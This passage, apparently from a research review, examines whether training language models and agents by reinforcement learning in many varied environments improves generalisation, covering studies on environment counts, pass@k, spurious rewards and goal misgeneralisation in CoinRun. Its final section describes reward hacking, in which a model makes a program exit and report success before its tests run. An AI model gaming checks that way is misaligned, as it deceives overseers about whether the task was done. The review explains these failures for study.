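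A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail, so Zeng and colleagues adapted the difficulty to the model. Each environment has numbered difficulty levels. In the sorting environment, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d, which means three at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about 20 at level 20.

Training starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the highest level it has reached, over at least 128 attempts, the next level opens. Problems come only from the highest four levels opened so far, so the easy ones drop out. Each environment has its own level, since a model may be good at sorting and bad at Sudoku.

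Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of difficulty. A model trained only on levels 0 and 1 mastered them and stopped learning. When the range was 0 to 100, few problems were useful. By the formula, a list at level 100 has about 41,000 numbers, far more than the model's answer could hold. A fixed range of 0 to 20 worked fairly well for sorting, but it matched the test's range, which nobody would normally know in advance. Adaptive difficulty did about as well or better without that advantage.

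Choosing one range of levels by hand becomes impractical with many environments. When models trained in 256 environments at once, the highest level they had reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 depending on the environment. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels, but all four models tested did worse with it. XLand's agents had also learned little until their developers filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard.

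### From one environment to 256

To measure the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and used the same training set-up to train models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others. Each collection contained all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, and the collection of four added division, sorting and a number game. The collection of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

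For all four starting models, accuracy in the 50 held-out environments rose as the number of training environments increased. One model had 7 billion weights and had only been pre-trained. The other three had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned to reason step by step, two of them partly through reinforcement learning.

A shortage of fresh problems can't explain this, because the multiplication program alone can generate as many as needed. The Procgen experiments showed that training on more levels of one game helps with new levels of that game, and here the number of different environments mattered too. However, the experiment used only one sequence of collections of environments, and multiplication may be an unusually poor environment to train in alone.

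The held-out environments also came from the same pool as the training ones, and some were very similar to them. For example, the test set included a puzzle called CountdownClose, and the training set of 256 included one called CountdownEqual. Models were also trained to count minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight) and tested on finding one. A larger training set is more likely to include something similar to any given test problem, so the curve may partly reflect how often the model had practised similar problems.

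These may not be separate environments under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The model always reads one problem and writes one answer. Only the goal and how the answer is checked change, which is closer to adding tasks than to changing the rules under which an agent acts.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training in all 400 environments improved a model's results outside them. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had nearly stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours in the 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours instead raised it by 0.49 points.

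This is good evidence that practice on artificial puzzles can improve performance on tests designed for other purposes. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number of environments, since the new training also had adaptive difficulty and problems the model had never seen. In a second comparison, a different model was trained for the same number of steps either in the 400 environments or on 103,000 difficult maths problems. Training in the environments led to an average score about two points higher, with the clearest advantage on programming and logic tests. The two kinds of training led to about equal scores on one well-known maths competition.

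### Other counts

Several other groups varied the number of environments in 2026, but most had less control over what else changed. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on either 25,000 real problems from programming contests or 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. Training on the synthetic problems led to better results on maths tests, which were outside the training data, and made the model more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten tries. But one set was real and the other synthetic, so the number of environments wasn't the only difference between them.

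In *EnvFactory* (2026), models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights learned to call software tools, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. All three did better on a separate test of tool use when they trained in 75 environments instead of 50, and better again with the full set of 85. The paper describes diminishing returns because the second gain was smaller. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if each environment helped equally.

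*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) uses far more environments, each a software project that a model has to rebuild in full. The score on a separate test of the same skill was 23.8% without these environments, 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with 5,577. The paper says that the gains become more pronounced after 3,000, but the score rose at a nearly steady rate, by about 4.2 points per thousand environments up to that point and 3.8 afterwards. The figures do support its other claim, that adding environments was still improving the score. This is evidence about varied training in general more than about reinforcement learning, and every environment involves the same kind of work.

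*Agent-World* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. Software agents search the web for data on a subject, organise it into a database, and write tools for reading and changing the database. A model then learns by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with these tools, and its performance on outside tests rose with the number of environments. Although the subjects vary widely, the model always acts by calling tools that work on a database, and the outside tests also involve calling tools.

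### Training in one place and testing in another

Models have much more trouble when the commands and feedback change as well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments in which a model acts over many turns. WebShop and ALFWorld are the shopping site and household game described earlier. In SearchQA, the model answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from recipes based on the game *Minecraft*, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid and follows instructions.

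They trained a separate copy of a model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. These are the scores out of 100 for a model with 7 billion weights:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
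| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised scores by an average of 41 points in that environment and 3 points in the others. Training in four of the five environments raised the average score in the others, while training in BabyAI lowered it by about 3 points. Across the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, scores rose in 15 and fell in 5.

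Although the same model transferred weakly to new environments, it did learn general skills within an environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Xi and colleagues explain the pattern by how the environments work and what knowledge they require. SearchQA helped most with WebShop because both involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste its whole instruction into the shop's search box, whereas the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked them out of long pages. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the model trained in it came to rely on the list. WebShop has no such list, and that model's score there fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

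They suggest that models had trouble transferring to ALFWorld and SearchQA because both accept only exact commands and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." This explanation is incomplete, because TextCraft is also strict about commands and rewards only success, yet all four models trained in other environments improved on it. Xi and colleagues classify their environments by five properties, and ALFWorld and TextCraft match on all five.

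In some failures, the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. On one SearchQA question, a model trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly identical searches and got the same results each time. The model trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific and found the answer.

### Would a second environment help?

Xi and colleagues also trained models in two environments, one after the other, and tested them in the remaining three. Adding a second environment didn't reliably improve transfer. Models trained in WebShop and then in another environment gained 10 to 16 points in TextCraft. But all three models that started in TextCraft got worse at ALFWorld, although training in TextCraft alone had helped there. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft also cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

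The order of the environments also mattered. A model that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored almost 16 points higher in TextCraft than one that trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suspect that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step towards SearchQA, where feedback is scarce.

Learning a second environment rarely made a model forget the first. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments also worked well, with similar results whether they were learned in sequence or mixed together. This shows that one model can learn several environments without much interference, unlike the image classifiers that gradually lost their ability to learn. But the five-environment results aren't evidence of generalisation, because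 no unseen environment was left to test.

### Harder environments can beat similar ones

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found less transfer than Xi and colleagues. They trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as training went on, while scores in the training environment rose. The results may differ from Xi and colleagues' because Liu and colleagues' models already had some practice in environments later used as tests, so their scores there had further to fall.

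Similarity was a poor guide to which environment to train in. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with tasks much like ALFWorld's household chores. Yet training in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, improved performance in SciWorld more than training in ALFWorld did.

Liu and colleagues found that models transferred better from environments with more information to read and more planning to do. They compared only four environments, too few to establish this, so they tested the first property by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the model saw in training. This didn't change the task, but it consistently improved transfer to other environments. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even when it didn't improve the score in the training environment.

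### Varying the software around the model

A language model acts through a program called a harness, which gives it instructions, offers it tools, returns their results and manages its record of earlier steps, so the same task can look quite different through another harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training a model with varied harnesses helps it use new ones.

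Bai and colleagues made three versions of each of a harness's five parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, has meaningless names and includes decoys that do nothing. Other versions bury the results in technical data, summarise earlier steps to save space, or require a plan before the model acts. They chose 18 harnesses for training so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together exactly twice. They then tested the models on 18 other harnesses, using new office-style tasks such as research and file handling.

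With one common training method, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 31.1 across three sets of tasks on the unseen combinations after training on a single harness, and 40.9 after training on the 18 harnesses. All the parts had appeared in training, so this is mainly evidence that the model could handle familiar parts in new combinations. Claude Code, a commercial harness made by Anthropic, is a harder test because it isn't built from these parts. Training on 18 harnesses instead of one raised the average there from 28.6 to 37.2. A model with 30 billion weights also improved on both tests.

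How much training on many harnesses helps depends on which single harness it is compared with. Bai and colleagues tried three other single harnesses, and the model trained on the best of them scored 36.1 on Claude Code, almost as high as the model trained on all 18. That harness had decoy tools, cluttered results and heavily shortened records, and it required the model to plan and check its progress. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that irrelevant information in training improves transfer, and it suggests that a single demanding harness can provide much of the benefit of many.

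Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than the same amount of training on the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. A likely reason is that the model had too little practice with each of the 243. Over 300 training steps of 16 tasks each, it used a harness 4,800 times, which is about 267 times each for 18 harnesses but 20 times each for 243. Training on 18 harnesses picked at random also gave worse results than training on the balanced set.

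Bai and colleagues distinguish this kind of variety from adding environments. But by Zhang and colleagues' definition, new tool names and new forms of feedback change the environment, because they change the available actions and what the agent observes. On that reading, the study directly tests whether varying part of the rules prepares a model for new versions of that part, and its results support Shah's rule about coloured pyramids.

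### How different, how many and how large?

The steady gains in *RLVE* are consistent with the poor transfer from BabyAI to WebShop. Xi and colleagues trained their models in only one or two environments before testing them in an unseen one, and Zeng and colleagues also found that training in a single environment was the least effective. The unseen tasks were also closer to the training tasks in *RLVE*, where the problems were new but the model still read a question and wrote an answer. A model that moves from BabyAI to WebShop has to use new commands, read a different kind of page and do without its list of actions.

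Training in more environments has helped most clearly when the unseen environments shared a format with the training ones, such as written puzzles, tools that work on a database, or software projects. It is uncertain how far this would carry over to a new format. Testing it would require nested collections like those of Zeng and colleagues, but with environments as different from one another as the five used by Xi and colleagues. Each collection would need the same amount of training. The results with 243 harnesses suggest repeating the comparison with different amounts of training, since a large collection might seem not to help only because the model had too little practice in each environment.

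Model size doesn't explain the differences well. Xi and colleagues' models with 3 and 7 billion weights both gained about 3 points on average in unseen environments, but different training environments helped them. Training on TextCraft slightly harmed the smaller model but helped the larger one more than any other environment did, while BabyAI helped the smaller model and harmed the larger. In the experiment with software projects, a model with 35 billion weights gained more than two smaller ones. Bai and colleagues' larger model gained less from varied harnesses than their smaller one under one training method, and slightly more under the other.

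In *EnvScaler* (2026), reinforcement learning in synthetic environments improved a very small model, with 1.7 billion weights, on two outside tests of tool use but made it slightly worse on a third. The paper suggests that small models are more easily misled by unreliable rewards. All of these models are small by current standards. They had also been pre-trained, so some of the transfer may come from skills they already had.

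## Does reinforcement learning create the generalisation or draw on pre-training?

A language model's success in a new environment may come from reinforcement learning or from pre-training. If it comes from pre-training, it is another case of varied text making a network generalise, and doesn't show that varied environments do the same in reinforcement learning. The gains on held-out puzzles in *RLVE* fit either explanation. XLand's agents had no pre-training, but they only had to handle new goals in a familiar world.

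### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers usually try to separate the two explanations with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a model's score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a model faces 100 maths problems. On 80 of them, 10% of its attempts succeed, and it never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 is 8%. With 100 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve each of the 80 at least once, so its pass@100 is 80%. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on those 80 problems to 90% and does nothing for the other 20. Pass@1 rises to 72%, while pass@100 stays at 80%. The trained model is far more useful, but it solves no problem that the old one couldn't have solved with enough attempts.

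Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts at each problem, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it.

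A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one to 23 of 25. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ones.

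Making good solutions more likely shouldn't by itself lower pass@100, so the overtaking needs another explanation. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes it to the way training shifts probability between problems. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%. Training has made the model better at A but worse at B, which is a real loss, but it doesn't show a limit that no method could overcome.

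*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the original model already contains. This depends on what "contains" means, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability and so, in the strictest sense, already contains nearly every solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed eventually, which is why they limit k, the number of attempts, to practical values such as 128 or 1,024. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore always depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

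Even by that standard, some later results go against Yue and colleagues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though the model also stopped solving a growing number of other problems. Luck may account for some of the apparent gains, because a problem that the model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

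In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write formal specifications for programs through reinforcement learning. With up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the earlier model did not, while the earlier model solved one that the trained model did not. The trained model also solved more problems with eight attempts than the earlier one did with 256. These differences are unlikely to be due to luck.

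*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind in models that use tools. On one class of tasks, the trained model was slightly worse when given one attempt but four percentage points better when given 64.

According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Liu et al. (2025) argue in the ProRL project that prolonged reinforcement learning across diverse domains expands what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite ProRL's success on synthetic reasoning tasks where the original models were weak. This is encouraging for the thesis that varied training makes models generalise, but because the training was both long and diverse, it doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of length.

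### Combining what a model already knows

Reinforcement learning might also add an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 small functions that change a string of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, so a model couldn't guess from the name what each one did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts marks around each letter, so func_15(func_16(aab)) is «a»«b».

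A model with 8 billion weights first learned each function from worked examples. It then trained by reinforcement learning on problems that gave only the functions' names, and the researchers tested it on functions left out of this second stage. Reinforcement learning on chains of two functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. With reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy on chains of three stayed near zero.

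On chains of five, the trained model's advantage over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen the advantage disappear as attempts increased. The advantage did shrink with more attempts on chains of one or two, which the starting model could already solve if given enough of them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue and colleagues mostly tested easier problems like these, where training does little to push a model to learn anything new.

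The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. Without reinforcement learning, a model that had learned Countdown's basic steps solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on the string problems raised this to 35%. A model that practised the same string problems but had not learned Countdown's basic steps failed completely at Countdown.

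Other groups have had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate maths skills, but models that had mastered two skills almost always failed to combine them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts, even when it knew how to solve each part.

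The studies probably disagree partly because their models differed in how often they succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some chains of two, so it earned some rewards to learn from. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could carry out every step reliably and still fail to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of practice with worked combinations gave them some early successes, and reinforcement learning then helped substantially. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on the starting model.

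### Improving without useful rewards

If a model improves when its rewards contain no information about the right answer, it can't have learned the answers from the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. These are its gains on a standard set of maths problems:

| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
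|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards barely improved models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers therefore think that training drew out something specific to Qwen's pre-training. One candidate is Qwen's tendency to write Python code as it reasons, although it cannot run the code. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

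This habit can't explain the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is about half the gain from random rewards. The 49.4% starting score may also be an underestimate. Graphcore Research's blog post *Spurious Rewards* reports a challenge that puts it at 64.3%. In that case, random rewards would have added only about 6.5 points.

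Researchers disagree about how the useless rewards affect models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such rewards activate memorised shortcuts. Shao and colleagues found that on maths questions written after the models' training data ended, the weaker rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points and rewarding right answers worked clearly better, which fits the contamination explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believe is uncontaminated, and instead found that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are.

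According to a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, the training algorithm can favour whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random, because it limits how far each update can change a probability.

A model may not need any reinforcement learning to show an ability it already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies how starting an answer with one or two specific tokens can make a base model reason more accurately. The improvement is larger than the longer answers alone would explain. A higher maths score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, particularly in a Qwen model. The results in *AuXSpec* and on the string functions are harder to explain as abilities the model already had.

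### Rewards or worked answers?

Reinforcement learning might generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked answers, even when both start from the same pre-trained model. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues compared the two on tasks where the rules or the images changed between training and testing. For example, a king in a card game might count as 10 in training and 13 in the test. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with both kinds of change, while fine-tuned models tended to keep following the old rules. But reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning had made the format of the model's answers consistent.

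Later studies trace much of this difference to the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning often uses one fixed instruction. The model can then fit the training data without using the instruction, as with Shah's yellow pyramids. Models fine-tuned on varied instructions followed new ones. When the training data also included step-by-step reasoning, the models handled harder tasks too, and matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

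*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by giving fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same total number of attempted solutions. Fine-tuning on a mixture of worked answers from two sources generalised better than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning did worse on out-of-distribution problems when the worked answers covered too few ways of solving them. These results support the claim that varied data help a network generalise, and weaken the claim that learning from reward has a special advantage. That advantage remains in some cases, since Yuan and colleagues' model never got above 2.6% on chains of three when it was fine-tuned on its own correct answers to chains of two.

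Fine-tuning on varied worked answers can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) drew two equal-sized sets of fine-tuning examples from the same pool, one with more varied reasoning steps. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on the more varied set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 in environments left out of fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning it had been slightly less accurate, but its attempts included both successes and failures on more problems, so it had more to learn from.

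### Controlling what the model has read

Most of the models in this dispute learned from text that outsiders can't inspect. The most informative experiments avoid this problem by pre-training small models on data the researchers generated themselves.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program can lengthen a problem by adding operations, or tell the same problem as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the first experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as right only if every step was correct.

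On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to about 42 points, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Neither stage of training had included these longer problems, and the original model almost never solved them. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't bring these gains.

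This result is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend an ability beyond what pre-training provided. It also explains why earlier studies disagreed, since standard maths and programming tests resemble the models' existing training data. But the new problems were longer combinations of familiar operations, so the result shows generalisation to longer problems, not to new rules.

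In a second experiment, pre-training included problems of every length in one setting, say the zoo, but only the simplest ones in another, say the school. Reinforcement learning then gave the model equal practice in both, at every length. The model still failed at the school problems if they had made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, but it learned to solve even the longest ones if they had made up 1%.

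The reinforcement learning data included the second setting, so this wasn't a test of transfer to an unseen one. Even so, 100,000 practice problems couldn't make up for the missing pre-training, probably because the model hardly ever got a problem right and so had almost no rewards to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in ordinary language models. With pass-or-fail rewards, they completely failed to learn a behaviour that they had almost never produced beforehand.

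A little extra training before reinforcement learning can get a model past this point. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tried mid-training, an extra round of next-token prediction on problems close to those used in reinforcement learning. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the computing power for reinforcement learning worked best on those problems, while mid-training with a little reinforcement learning worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

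### A chess player's education

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how much pre-training and reinforcement learning each contribute. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games. They then used examples to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only if every move was right.

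The better a model predicted human moves after pre-training, the better it tended to solve puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on how much reinforcement learning the comparison assumed. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The advantage of better pre-training therefore lasted through reinforcement learning.

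Reinforcement learning still changed what the models did. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@16 hardly rose except in the smallest models.

A model can still find a move that it plays less than 5% of the time. If it plays the right move 4% of the time, it has a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take more than 15,000 attempts on average. Making each move more likely could therefore make the whole solution practical to find, even though the model could already produce each move. This is close to what happened with the string functions.

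A model may need only a little pre-training before it can benefit from reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tested reinforcement learning at different points while pre-training a model on data rich in reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 after as few as 4 billion tokens of pre-training. The paper also found that adding targeted material to the pre-training data sometimes worked better than using a larger model.

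### An experiment that could separate the two

The controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build on simple skills from pre-training but has trouble starting without them. However, neither Zhang, Neubig and Yue nor Shen and colleagues varied the number of different environments used for reinforcement learning, and the thesis depends on the effect of that number.

A better test would vary both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Researchers could pre-train copies of a network on known collections of text, only some of which include simple examples of the skills that the test environments need. They could then train each copy by reinforcement learning in 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with the same total amount of practice, and test it in environments whose rules appear in neither stage. Other copies would learn from worked answers in the same training environments,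 to show whether reward improves generalisation beyond what varied data achieves alone.

If the generalisation comes from pre-training, pass@k in the new environments should depend on the pre-training text and hardly change with the number of training environments. If reinforcement learning creates it, pass@k should rise with the number of training environments, even for copies of the model whose pre-training text lacked the relevant skills. Given the arithmetic experiments, it is more likely that additional environments help only the copies that already have some of those skills, which would be a mixed result.

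An easier first step would be to measure pass@k on the 50 held-out environments in *RLVE*, before training and after training on each collection. If the models trained in 256 environments still had an advantage at several hundred attempts, it would be hard to argue that they had only become more reliable at what they could already do. The result still wouldn't show where the underlying skills came from, because nobody controlled the text used in pre-training.

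## Does varied training also settle which goal an agent pursues?

A low score in a new environment can mean that an agent's skills didn't carry over, or that the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts competently but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network represents or wants anything.

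*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both failures. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, often alongside a bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, although its observations included its reward. Because it kept its skills, it scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

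### The coin at the end of the level

Cobbe and colleagues described the aim of CoinRun as collecting the coin at the end of the level, but their levels never separated getting the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, far more than agents had needed to play new levels well, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

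The agents did pick up some coins by accident, so their collection rate alone could be mistaken for partial success at finding coins. In a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed.

Four invented levels show why the training couldn't settle the goal. Touching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any:

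| Level | Position of the coin | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for going to the right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two pits | Right edge | 10 | 10 |
| B: a tall staircase | Right edge | 10 | 10 |
| C: three monsters | Right edge | 10 | 10 |
| D: a pit and a monster | High ledge, halfway along | 10 | 0 |

On levels A to C, going to the right edge and going to the coin both earn full reward, and they would still earn equal reward on another 100,000 levels of this kind. Adding level D lowers the average reward for going to the right edge to 7.5, so training now favours going to the coin.

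The thesis predicts both the agents' skill and their mistake. Because the obstacles varied, a general ability to run and jump earned more reward than a memorised route. But the coin was always at the edge, so agents earned no more for seeking the coin than for seeking the edge. Variety removes a confusion between two features only when the training cases separate them, as with the yellow pyramids in Shah's Alignment Newsletter. Langosco and colleagues add that this failure requires training on varied levels, because an agent trained on only a few has no skills to carry over.

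### How many levels must separate the goals?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and larger shares helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level. The agent was extrapolating, since most of the test positions were outside the training range.

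Agents in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Rare separating levels may fail because ignoring them costs so little. If one level in 1,000 is like level D, an agent that always runs to the right edge loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this into a theorem. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a policy can fall and still count as good enough, with reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If

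α ≤ ε,

then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can be good enough. The theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, not that it will.

In their experiments on three small maze games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

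### Which goal does the agent learn?

When two goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent pursues depends on which the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects, and the agents' choices usually depended more on shape. It would be hard to predict from either experiment what an agent would do in a different set-up.

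Each agent's choices still followed a largely consistent ranking of the objects, although nothing in training had required one. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

The order of training mattered too. Most of the agents had a second stage of training with a different object, and they kept some of their preference for the first object's colour and shape. For example, if both objects were red, the agent's preference for red grew and it learned much less about the second object's shape. This suggests that cases that separate the features may work less well if they come after an agent has learned to prefer the wrong one, though Brown and Young didn't compare early and late variety directly.

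Even "go to the right edge" could describe more than one goal. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a separate estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy was therefore to keep going right, even past the wall where the estimate was highest.

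### When the reward is wrong

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels did not settle which goal the agent would learn. In reward hacking, the reward is flawed, so an agent can earn it without doing what the designers intended. For example, a language model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests can solve the problem, or it can write a command that makes the program exit and report success before the tests run. Training reinforces both approaches if the checker accepts them.

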